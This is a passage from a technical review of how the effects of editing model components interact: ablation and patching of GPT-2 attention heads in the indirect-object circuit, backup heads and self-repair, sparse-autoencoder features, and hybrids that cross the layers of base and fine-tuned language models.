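Correcting the covariances makes almost no difference in any combination. Correcting the averages and the scenarios together gains 0.221, while the separate gains sum to 0.099. Alzahrani's Shapley-Taylor score for this pair is +0.120, or 55% of the gain from correcting everything. That score includes a third of the triple term.

But the interaction estimate of 0.120 has a margin of ±0.184, so the interaction could be anywhere from −0.06 to +0.30. Alzahrani accepts that the joint repair helps and records the interaction as unresolved, which seems right. The seven gains split exactly into seven terms, but the terms are still uncertain because each gain is estimated from six runs. If the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, about 15 runs would exclude zero, provided the estimate stayed at 0.120. Alzahrani suggests 20 to 30,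 and reports that the study's main experiments take about 25 minutes on a single processor core, so more runs would have needed little computing time.

Even a well-measured interaction here might have two explanations. The optimiser may need good averages and good scenarios together, or the partly repaired versions may do badly because they combine averages from past returns with scenarios from a generator that implies different averages. Such a conflict would lower the two separate gains without changing the joint gain, so the interaction would look larger.

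The joint gain of 0.22 is also much smaller than the gain of 0.68 from bypassing the generator, although both experiments replace the optimiser's input. The two experiments used separately trained generators with different starting scores, and Alzahrani concludes that he cannot explain the difference from the available runs. The eight-way experiment also recorded only the Sharpe ratio, so its results cannot show whether a combination scored better by allowing larger losses along the way, which he checks for elsewhere in the study.

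### Repairs that a later module hides

The regime detector may still be poor even if supplying the true regime does not help, because the generator may be masking the repair. A later module that ignores its input hides every earlier repair, and one that merely works badly can hide a repair too. Suppose a system's score is the product of its detector's quality and its generator's quality, each between 0 and 1. If the detector is at 0.2 and the generator at 0.1, the score is 0.02. A perfect detector raises it to 0.1, a gain of 0.08 that measurement error could easily obscure. A perfect generator raises it to 0.2, a gain of 0.18. But if the generator is already perfect, a perfect detector raises the score from 0.2 to 1, a gain of 0.8. Both repairs together gain 0.98, so their interaction term is 0.98 − 0.08 − 0.18 = +0.72, which cannot be inferred from either single repair.

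This resembles Alzahrani's market, where the generator lost most of the regime information it received. The optimiser masked little. When Alzahrani swapped bull-market scenarios for crisis scenarios, the optimiser's portfolio moved 118% as far as the ideal policy's does, and in a similar direction. The generator is therefore a convincing bottleneck. The evidence on the detector is weak even apart from masking, since the margin of ±0.153 allows a gain of up to 0.19.

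Alzahrani tested the generator with both the estimated and the true regime, but tested the bypass only with the true regime. Running the bypass with the estimated regime too, and comparing its two versions in paired runs, would help settle the question. The comparison would show how much the detector's mistakes worsen the results when the generator is bypassed.

The choice of actions can hide value in the same way. Alzahrani compared policies that are always given the true regime with the best fixed mix of two standard portfolios. A policy that could only switch between those two portfolios gained 0.07 ± 0.08 in Sharpe ratio, which might be zero. A policy with its own portfolio for each regime gained 0.28 ± 0.08 from the same information. Someone who ran only the first comparison could have concluded that knowing the regime has almost no value.

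A partial repair is even harder to interpret. Alzahrani retrained the generator with more examples of crises and more steps for producing each scenario. The generated difference between bull-market and crisis returns rose from 47% of its true size to 186%. Its direction across the ten assets became almost right, but its overall error grew. The Sharpe ratio changed by +0.075 ± 0.174. A true map avoids this ambiguity because it cannot correct one fault while introducing another, but a later module can still hide its benefit.

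## Edits to attention heads and features in trained models

Nobody knows the true map of an attention head in a trained language model, so researchers can only compare the results of their edits with what else they know about the heads. The best-understood heads are the 26 that form a circuit in GPT-2 small.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out by hand how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". They assigned 26 of the model's 144 heads to seven groups. A label such as 9.6 gives the layer and then the head, both numbered from 0.

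| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that "Mary" has occurred before |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at each position which token came before it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that record to detect the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring the position of the repeated name to the end of the prompt, which turns the name movers away from it |
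| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "John" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Push the output towards the wrong name |
| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Matter more once the name movers have gone |

Testing heads one at a time did not reveal the backups. The team had to replace all three name movers first and then look for heads whose direct effect on the logit difference exceeded 2%. They picked eight, a choice they called arbitrary. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, only four of the eight behave like name movers. Two others attend equally to both names, one attends to the first "Mary", and one attends to the second "Mary" and lowers its logit.

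Few published circuits are based on joint removals of this kind, so this one has become the usual benchmark for newer methods. It is still a human description of the model, and some of its labels are more accurate than others.

### Removing a head and restoring it

Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, in which the second prompt changes all the names and repeats none. For each head, they measured the effect under noising (NIE), the effect under denoising (PIE) and INT, which is NIE minus PIE. The table gives the averages in logits for eight of the heads, all with 95% margins below 0.08.

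| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
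| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 has the largest PIE in the model, but removing it from the intact run causes a loss of only 0.294 logits. Head 9.6 copies the right name to the output, yet removing it makes that name more likely, and the head ranks third from the bottom by NIE.

The negative heads probably explain this. Head 10.7 normally lowers the logit difference by 1.25, but it raises the difference by 0.27 after the three name movers are removed. Removing a name mover therefore reduces the support for "John" and may also reduce the opposition to it. For head 9.6, the drop in opposition and any help from other heads seem to outweigh the loss of support.

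The S-inhibition heads and the groups before them show the reverse pattern, with almost no PIE and a large NIE. This is partly because the second prompt contains neither "John" nor "Mary". Head 8.6 signals which name to avoid, but a name mover that receives this signal on the second prompt has neither name to copy. A saved output of head 9.9 already contains "John", so it raises the "John" logit in almost any run.

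Each direction therefore misses a different part of the circuit. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are among the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them, head 5.5, is in the top 26 by PIE. The four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

The averages also describe individual prompts poorly. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompt pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean. With 1,000 pairs the mean is precise, but a researcher who tested a head on only a few prompts could easily get the wrong sign.

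### How the second prompt changes the ranking

To see how often the two directions disagree, Vaidvanathan and colleagues computed the rank correlation between NIE and PIE over all heads for five tasks, in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. A correlation of 1 means that noising and denoising rank the heads identically.

In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the second prompt only changes one word between singular and plural. It was 0.603 for a test of gender bias. On the IOI task, it was 0.919 when the second prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it replaced all the names. Both IOI results used the same model and heads, so the difference between them comes only from the choice of second prompt.

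Another task, greater-than, uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which a sensible answer completes with a number above 41. In the second prompt, the first year ends in 01 instead. The correlation was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and only 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. On the IOI task with new names, it fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

These low figures may overstate the disagreement. A rank correlation counts every head equally, and most heads have almost no effect on a given task, so small differences can reorder them at random. But as the table shows, the heads with the largest effects in GPT-2 small, which a researcher would report, also change rank.

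Swapping the two names also hides the induction heads, so high agreement doesn't mean that the second prompt was a good choice. In a 2020 study of gender bias, Jesse Vig and colleagues found that NIE and PIE were nearly equal for attention heads, and they assumed no interaction in their framework. Their second prompts changed a single pronoun, and this similarity may have encouraged the assumption. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched outputs of six IOI heads from their original values to their values on a very different prompt, the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

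### Interactions between particular heads

INT measures how a head interacts with the rest of the model as a whole, so it cannot identify which other heads are involved. To identify them, Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced heads in pairs and computed the pairwise interaction terms.

They paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine heads in the earlier groups. All 36 interaction terms were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, as we would expect if the S-inhibition heads pass on what the earlier heads detect. The eight terms that pair an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover were all positive, from 0.112 to 0.630, because the harm from the negative heads depends on the S-inhibition signal. Without head 8.6, the harm from each negative head falls by about half.

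These terms largely cancel when added together. The 36 negative terms sum to −3.49 logits and the eight positive ones to +2.62. For the circuit as a whole, the 26 single effects sum to 5.66 and the joint drop is 4.75, so the interaction terms of every order inside the circuit sum to −0.91. A researcher who saw only the 5.66 and the 4.75 might think the heads interact weakly.

The circuit's net interaction of −0.91 is also much smaller in magnitude than the −2.52 between the circuit and the other heads, so removing every head harms performance less than removing the circuit alone. In 2024 Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues found the same pattern when they cut connections between components instead of replacing whole heads.

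In the pair measurements, heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, three of the four backups that behave like name movers, had almost the same effect with or without the name movers. Their interaction with the name movers as a group was at most 0.02 in size. This is surprising because a backup that does the same job as the name movers should have a larger effect once they are gone. The three heads' INT is negative, so something in the intact model reduces their effect, but it does not seem to be the name movers.

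The largest changes were in two backups that behave less like name movers. The effect of head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of head 11.2, which normally pushes the output towards the wrong name, went from −0.36 to +0.24. The eight backups' separate interactions with the name-mover group add up to 1.06 logits, and head 11.2 contributes 0.60 of them. Much of the repair in this circuit may therefore come from a head that stops pushing the output towards the wrong name.

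MLPs can also back each other up, as attention heads do. An earlier study of the greater-than task in GPT-2 small had described the first MLPs as a chain in which most rely on those before them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the MLPs with their average outputs on prompts whose year ended in 01. Replacing MLP 1 lowered their measure of performance by 0.374, replacing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, and replacing both lowered it by 1.107. The joint drop exceeds the sum of the single drops by 0.216, and this positive interaction indicates that each MLP partly compensates when the other is replaced. The interaction was +0.194 when they used values from individual prompts instead of averages, so the finding holds with both kinds of replacement. MLP 0, by contrast, had a negative interaction with each of the next three MLPs, as expected if they form a chain.

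### Self-repair after the name movers have gone

Self-repair is a model's tendency to keep much of its performance after an edit because other components change what they do. Gong and colleagues measured it in the IOI circuit by setting heads to zero. The intact model had a logit difference of 2.57 on their prompts.

| Heads set to zero | Sum of single effects | Joint drop | Sum of interaction terms |
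|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |

The effects are nearly additive within each group. The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, which is larger than the drop from either group alone.

Pair terms probably do not explain all of it. The average backup has a single effect of 0.046 with the name movers in place and 0.102 without them, so the total for the eight backups grows from 0.37 to 0.82. This rise of 0.45 includes every interaction term that links exactly one backup to the name movers. The remaining 0.27 or so must come from terms with at least one name mover and at least two backups, which have order 3 or higher. This means that the backups also begin to compensate for one another once the name movers are gone.

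Gong and colleagues also measured how much each head writes directly towards the right name. Removing the name movers took away 2.52 logits of direct contribution, yet the logit difference fell by only 0.28. The direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Gong and colleagues emphasise this increase, but the contribution of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. Those heads include the two negative name movers, so a good part of self-repair also seems to come from heads writing less strongly against the right name.

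A backup's contribution could increase just because of normalisation. Removing heads changes the size of the residual stream, so the normalisation before each later component rescales what remains. When Gong and colleagues fixed the scaling factors at their values from the intact run, the backups kept 81% of the growth in their effects. Rescaling therefore explains at most a modest part of that growth.

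To test whether the response matters for the output, they removed the name movers and held the backups' outputs at their values from the intact run, so the backups could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, twice the drop from removing the name movers alone.

### Searching for backups

Gong and colleagues tested conditional co-ablation, which ranks heads by how much their effect grows. They used the three name movers as the known set and counted the eight published backups as the correct answers among 141 candidates. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, so 0.5 is chance.

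| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Growth, using pair terms only | 0.927 |

Much of the improvement comes from subtracting the intact effect, because this removes heads that matter in both states. Interaction terms above order 2 add little to the ranking, although they make up a substantial part of the joint drop.

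Even with a high AUC, many top-ranked heads are false positives, because only 8 of the 141 candidates are correct. Four of the top eight heads were published backups, as were six of the top 20. With so few positives, the 95% interval for the AUC is wide, from 0.885 to 0.986, but the interval for the best gradient-based score ends at 0.828, so the difference is reliable for this circuit.

The matched controls are the strongest evidence. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth, in the damage caused by removing them and in the size of the resulting change in the logits. Removing these sets instead gave an AUC of about 0.40. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to any disturbance of similar size. All eight backups are in the last three layers, but their location does not explain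 the result, since the AUC was still 0.909 when only heads in those layers were compared. The choice of reference made little difference, with an AUC of 0.974 for averages and 0.961 for values from other prompts.

Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers, so their published list favours any method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy what they attend to, but contribute little in the intact model. They found five, three of which are on the published list. Conditional co-ablation found the five with an AUC of 0.983, while single effects scored 0.444. But ranking heads by their joint activity with the name movers, also without removing anything, reached 0.955. This is consistent with the proposition on intact-state scores, because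 the ranking compares heads with each other.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that three of the backups hardly respond to the loss of the name movers. The two studies used different references, but a more likely reason is that they measured different outputs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used the logit difference between the two names. Gong and colleagues used the change in all 50,257 logits, and for every backup, less than 1% of that change's squared magnitude lay along the difference between the names. A head's effect on the whole distribution can easily grow while its effect on the choice between "John" and "Mary" stays constant.

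Results beyond the published backups are more mixed. Gong and colleagues took four kinds of head as the known set, with three prompt templates for each, and measured how much of the repair each of the other heads accounted for. The growth scores correlated positively with this repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.20. This shows a relationship, but one too weak to identify particular heads reliably.

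They also tested eight other models with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters. The known set was each model's four strongest induction heads, and the task was to predict the second half of a repeated random sequence. In all eight models, removing these four heads plus ten chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing the four plus ten random heads. The ratio averaged 6.70, but choosing the ten heads by two gradient-based scores from the intact models gave averages of 6.59 and 6.86. Any method that finds important heads can do well on this test, whether or not those heads are backups, so the results are weak evidence that removing the known set first is an advantage.

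### Heads whose effects nearly add up

Interactions as large as those between name movers and backups are probably not typical of heads. Gong and colleagues report that the effects of heads in a random set of the same size were approximately additive, although they give no figures. Most heads have little effect on any one task, and heads with small effects usually have small interactions. But researchers rarely care about random sets, so sets of heads that matter to a task are a better test of additivity.

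Contextual entrainment is a language model's tendency to repeat words from earlier in the prompt. For example, the sentence "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" makes the model more likely to complete "The capital of China is" with "Tokyo". *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for attention heads whose removal reduces this effect, across 19 kinds of relation such as country and capital or tool and task. They measured the output as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the distracting one.

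They built three sets with no heads in common: one that helped across all relations, one for the family of relations, and one for the particular relation. They then set different combinations to zero and fitted the gains with a regression. A purely additive model explained 57.2% of the variance, almost as much as the 57.8% explained by a model with all the interaction terms. The results were similar in Mistral-7B (52.3% and 52.8%) and Qwen2.5-7B (55.3% and 56.0%).

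The small rise in explained variance makes the interactions look smaller than they are. If all eight combinations occur equally often, as the published coefficients suggest, a single effect of size b contributes b²/4 to the variance, while a pair interaction of size c contributes c²/16. The rest of the variance does not depend on which sets were removed, so it lowers the share explained by either kind of effect.

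In the fitted model with interactions, the three sets have single effects of 2.49, 0.74 and 0.89, which sum to 4.11. The four interaction terms are all positive and add 1.01, so the joint gain is about 5.12, or 1.25 times the sum. This is much closer to additive than the ratio of 1.9 for the name movers and their backups. The additive regression gives a joint gain of 4.85, which is closer to 5.12 than the sum of single effects is, because its coefficients are fitted to all the combinations and absorb part of the interactions.

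Interactions within each set may be stronger than those between the sets. Zheng and Shi scored each removal by the share of the distraction it undid, where 1 means all of it. The top 20 heads from the search over all relations scored 0.21, the top 40 scored 0.72 and the top 80 scored 1.46. Heads 21 to 40 added more than twice as much as the first 20. If effects were additive and the ranking reflected each head's effect, later heads would add less. But the search scored whole sets of heads, so its ranking may not follow the heads' single effects.

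A score of 1.46 also shows that setting the heads to zero does more than undo the distraction. On a sample of 100 prompts, Zheng and Shi instead replaced the outputs of the top 80 heads, only at the final token, with their outputs on the same question without the distracting sentence. This undid 60% of the distraction. The heads carry the distracting information, but much of the effect of setting them to zero may come from removing other things.

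### Features in a model of single cells

Researchers can also edit features, which are directions in the residual stream learned by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder represents each state of the stream as a sum of a few features out of thousands, and setting a feature to zero removes its part of the sum.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed combinations of features in Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells, with genes as its tokens. He tested eight triplets, each with one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. In seven triplets, the features belonged to the same biological process, such as cell division. He removed each triplet's features singly, in pairs and all together on 200 cells, and measured the effects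 on features in layer 17.

Among 5,000 effects on later features, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the three single effects in 94.1% of cases, about equal to it in 5.8% and larger in 0.14%. On average, the joint effect was 0.59 of the sum for triplets from the same process, compared with 0.75 for pairs.

Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy and concludes that the model has no logic gates that need several features at once. But when features back each other up, their joint effect exceeds the sum of their single effects, while a gate that needs all three features gives a joint effect of one third of the sum. A joint effect below the sum therefore fits serial dependence better than backup. Serial dependence is also plausible here because each triplet has features from three successive depths, and a later feature may depend on an earlier one.

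He also reports that redundancy increases with the number of features, but pair terms alone would produce that pattern. Suppose each single effect is 1. A ratio of 0.75 for pairs means a joint effect of 1.5 and a pair term of −0.5. With three such pairs and no triple term, the joint effect of all three features would be 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, or 0.50 of the sum of the single effects. The measured ratio is 0.59, so the triple term would be about +0.28 and would bring the joint effect closer to that sum.

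The study adds the sizes of the single effects and ignores their signs, which also makes a shortfall more likely. For example, if one removal raises a later feature by 1, another lowers it by 1, and the effects add perfectly, the joint effect is 0, but the study would compare it with a sum of 2. Random error biases the comparison in the same direction, because it makes small effects look larger and enters the sum three times but the joint effect only once. Joint effects almost never exceed the sum, which is still good evidence against strong backup among these features. It is less certain how much of the shortfall is a real interaction, and recalculating the ratios with signed effects would help settle this.

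### From effects to mechanisms

The drop caused by an edit cannot alone show what a component does, so researchers also need other evidence, such as where a head attends. In the intact model, the backup heads for IOI give the right name an average attention weight of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Head 10.6 gives it 0.29 but directly contributes only 0.07 logits, which rises to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. The attention pattern suggests that the head copies the name, and the edit shows when this affects the output, but neither result would be convincing alone.

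Comparing two tasks can show whether a set of heads has a specific role. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the strawberry in the picture was or what colour strawberries usually are. Patching identified 2.5–4.8% of the heads as important for choosing between the two answers. Setting all of these heads to zero at the last token switched 68–96% of the answers about usual colours to the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8–7.5% of the answers about the picture. General damage would be unlikely to produce such an uneven result, so these heads probably help the models to answer from memory when the picture shows a different colour.

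Counting changed answers is a poor way to measure interactions, however. Suppose removing either of two heads lowers the logit margin between two answers by 1, and the answer changes when the margin has fallen by 1.5. Removing one head leaves the answer unchanged, while removing both changes it. The count shows an interaction even though the effects on the margin add exactly.

A joint effect may not show how the heads are arranged, even when it is large and well controlled. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) used only the weights of GPT-2 small to group its heads by how closely each head's write directions match other heads' read directions. One group of 30 heads contained all five heads that Wang had identified as induction heads from their behaviour. Wang tested the group on random sequences that repeat once, where the model can predict the second half only by copying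 from the first. Fixing all 30 heads at their average outputs removed 94.7% of the benefit of the repetition, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8% of the benefit, so fixing the other 25 as well removes a further 33.9 percentage points. Wang describes the 25 as nearly inert individually and as redundant machinery for copying. They may be backups, but some may contribute a little each whether or not the induction heads are working. Fixing only the 25 would distinguish the two cases, because it would remove about 34% of the benefit if the two groups' effects add up and much less if the 25 act as backups.

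## Replacing components with those of another model or with written programs

A component from another model responds to its input, and a written program responds to the prompt, while an average or a saved output stays fixed. A researcher can therefore build a hybrid in which every part is a working function. When two systems give different outputs, the researcher can swap parts between them to find where the difference comes from.

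### Changed functions and changed inputs

Suppose a bank scores its customers by multiplying their savings by a coefficient. Last year the coefficient was 2 and a customer had savings of 10, so the score was 20. This year the coefficient is 3, the savings are 14 and the score is 42. The new coefficient with the old savings gives 30, so the new coefficient alone adds 10. The old coefficient with the new savings gives 28, so the new savings alone add 8. The score rose by 22, and the other 4 points are an interaction.

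With old and new functions f₁ and f₂, and old and new inputs x₁ and x₂, the three parts are

- changed function: f₂(x₁) − f₁(x₁)
- changed input: f₁(x₂) − f₁(x₁)
- interaction: f₂(x₂) − f₂(x₁) − f₁(x₂) + f₁(x₁)

They add up to f₂(x₂) − f₁(x₁) because the middle terms cancel. This is the subset identity for two components, written as gains. Budhathoki and colleagues (2022) average the two possible orders of replacement, which gives each cause half of the interaction. The coefficient then gets credit for 12 points and the savings for 10. A cause that hasn't changed gets no credit, since the interaction is 0 if either the function or the input stays the same.

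Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, had already studied systems with many mechanisms, such as a supply chain in which demand forecasts affect stock levels. They replace the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time and measure how the distribution of a chosen variable changes. Each mechanism's credit depends on the order of replacement, so they use Shapley values.

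If the researcher instead uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure the change in the joint distribution of all the variables, the total splits exactly into one part per mechanism. These parts are not single effects, because they can include interactions. Suppose X₁ affects X₂. The part for X₂ is an average over the new values of X₁, whereas replacing only the mechanism of X₂ would give an average over the old values. Any difference between the two averages is the interaction. Budhathoki and colleagues concede that the need for a reference distribution makes the split slightly less additive.

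### Crossing the early and late layers of two models

One can treat a transformer's late layers as the function and the state they receive from the early layers as the input. Zhou uses this division to test whether a change that fine-tuning made to the late layers works without the changes it made to the early ones.

Let U be the state from the early layers and L the late layers, each from either the base model B or its fine-tuned descendant D. The output Y(U, L) is the logit of the token that the descendant ranks first minus the logit of the token that the base model ranks first. Zhou runs all four combinations and computes

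Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

Δ_B is the effect of installing the fine-tuned late layers on the base state, and Δ_D is the effect of installing them on the descendant's own state. C is their interaction. It equals −I, so it has the same sign as INT. If C is positive, the late change works better with the early changes in place, and if C is negative, the two changes overlap.

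Zhou gives both models the same prompt and lets them generate text until their top tokens first differ, then measures the four outputs at that position. All four runs use the descendant's final normalisation and output matrix, so these cannot contribute to the difference.

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics. On mathematical prompts, its late layers raise the margin by 3.43 logits when applied to the base model's state and by 3.28 when applied to OpenMath2's own state. The difference, −0.15, is the interaction, and its interval includes 0. The late layers learned something substantial that also works on the base model's state.

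Other models derived from the same base model behave differently. Zhou compared seven of them on 1,400 prompts of various kinds, with the boundary at layer 19 of 32.

| Descendant of Llama-3.1-8B | Interaction C, in logits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 | −0.67 to −0.41 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | +0.46 | +0.42 to +0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.39 | +1.27 to +1.51 |
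| Meta Instruct | +1.57 | +1.45 to +1.69 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.65 | +1.56 to +1.74 |
| Tulu, after preference optimisation | +1.73 | +1.64 to +1.83 |
| Tulu, final version | +2.20 | +2.09 to +2.32 |

Further training alone does not produce a positive interaction. When Zhou continued training the base model on code or on biomedical text, the interactions on the common prompts were −0.002 and +0.018, respectively. The biomedical model's interaction rose to +0.28 on biomedical prompts, so the result also depends on the prompts.

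Zhou also tested five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from different families. On average, the tuned late layers added 0.76 logits when run on the base model's state and 2.44 when run on the tuned model's state, so about two thirds of their effect in the tuned model depends on the changes tuning made to the early layers. The tuned late layers moved the tuned model's preferred token to first place in 22% of cases on the base state and 51% on the tuned state.

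### A controlled change in the cue

The seven descendants differ in their data, training methods and much else, so comparing them cannot show why their interactions differ. Zhou therefore trained pairs of models that differed in one respect. Both models in a pair learned to give the same answers to the same problems in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML and reversed. One received the format as an ordinary instruction, while the other received a made-up code, such as "DAX", and had to learn which format it stood for.

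Both kinds of model used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time. The interaction was 5.56 logits higher with codes than with instructions in Qwen3-4B, and 4.18 logits higher in Llama-3.1-8B. The difference was positive in all six pairs, three for each base model, but ranged from 2.09 to 9.50 logits.

We would expect this result if the early layers learn to translate the code. The base model's early layers never learned the translation, so the state they pass on contains little information about the format. The result was not guaranteed, because the late layers could have learned the translation themselves. It shows that two models can learn identical responses and still divide the computation differently between early and late layers.

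The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. When Zhou used the target token's logit alone, without subtracting a competing token's, the shift in Qwen fell to 2.15 (interval 0.06 to 5.05), while the shift in Llama hardly changed. In Llama, the interaction was negative for all three models trained with instructions and for two of the three trained with codes. In those two cases, codes reduced the overlap between early and late changes but did not make the late changes depend on the early ones overall.

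### Whether the hybrids are compatible

A hybrid may perform badly just because its halves are incompatible. As with INT, such a mismatch raises C even when the late change doesn't depend on anything specific in the early layers. Zhou's checks address part of this problem.

Fine-tuning may have rotated the directions in which the model stores information. To test this, Zhou used half of the prompts to fit the rotation (or reflection) that best aligned the two models' states, then applied it to the other half. The average interaction over the five families was 1.609 logits before alignment and 1.615 after it, so a single global rotation does not explain the result. The test would not detect a mismatch that varied between prompts or was not a rotation.

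OpenMath2 is stronger evidence against a general mismatch. Fine-tuning changed its late layers enough to move the margin by more than three logits, but they still worked on the base model's state. Mismatch could be worse in other descendants.

The interaction was also positive in every family at every boundary. It averaged 1.67 logits with the boundary at 40% of the model's depth, 1.80 at 50%, 1.15 at 80%, and 0.34 when only the final block came from the tuned model. Some decline is expected because a later boundary leaves fewer changed layers above it.

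The choice of token matters more. The two original models differ by definition at their first disagreement, which may enlarge the interaction. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large. It is therefore best read as a measure of how the models' parts combine where the models disagree, and it may be much smaller at an average token.

### Locating a change by layer, position and part

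Early layers can also be the main source of a change. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Fine-tuning made the answers less accurate on average. For the two models with released checkpoints from each stage of training, Laubrock combined the early layers of one checkpoint with the later layers of another and traced the change to weights in the early layers.

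Laubrock also copied internal states between checkpoints at selected positions. From the middle of the network onwards, copying states at the question and answer cue, which follow the text, transferred the change, but copying states at the text's own positions did not. The two experiments are compatible because the first locates the weights that produce the change, while the second locates the positions where its effects appear at a given depth. On another task, judging whether negated statements were true, fine-tuning improved the answers, and the responsible weights were in the middle layers.

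A swap can replace just one part of each layer, such as its attention patterns. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies how cues in a prompt influence a model's answers, and exchanges recorded attention patterns between checkpoints. Swapping the patterns of a band of middle layers transferred 0.72 to 0.73 of the difference between checkpoints in Tulu and 0.61 to 0.62 in OLMo. Twenty random sets of six layers from outside the circuit transferred less than 0.3 in every test. Swapping three "reader" layers alone had an effect of about +0.5 in OLMo but −0.3 in Tulu, where the swap moved the behaviour away from that of the checkpoint that supplied the patterns. A component can therefore belong to a group that transfers a behaviour and still have the opposite effect when swapped alone.

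Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, replaced all the MLPs in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at once with those of the base model it was fine-tuned from. The hybrid's top token differed from the reasoning model's at 28.5% of positions, compared with 39.2% for the base model. On reasoning benchmarks the hybrid behaved much like the base model, so the changed attention layers are not enough to produce the reasoning behaviour, though they may still be necessary. Testing this would require the opposite hybrid, with the reasoning model's MLPs and the base model's attention layers, which would also give the interaction between the MLP and attention changes. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) builds hybrids in both directions at every layer boundary of three speech models.

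The exchanged part can even be text. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) had three successive checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct write out their reasoning on addition problems. Each checkpoint was then given the others' reasoning and asked for an answer. All three were more accurate with the final checkpoint's reasoning, and their accuracy was about equal when they were given the same reasoning. Training seems to have improved the reasoning the model writes more than its use of the reasoning it reads, with little sign of an interaction between the two.

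### The fine-tuning part of each layer

Zhou's method makes one cut through the model. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, compare the two versions of every layer during a single run of the fine-tuned model. Let P(x) and F(x) be the outputs of a pre-trained layer and its fine-tuned version on the same state x. The next state is

x′ = x + P(x) + [F(x) − P(x)]

P(x) is the pre-training component and F(x) − P(x) is the fine-tuning component. The split is exact because P(x) cancels, whatever kind of training produced F. Adding each component over all layers expresses the final state as the embedding plus a pre-training total and a fine-tuning total. The tuning contribution, or TuCo, compares the sizes of the two totals at the last token:

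TuCo = ‖fine-tuning total‖ / (‖pre-training total‖ + ‖fine-tuning total‖)

where size is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates.

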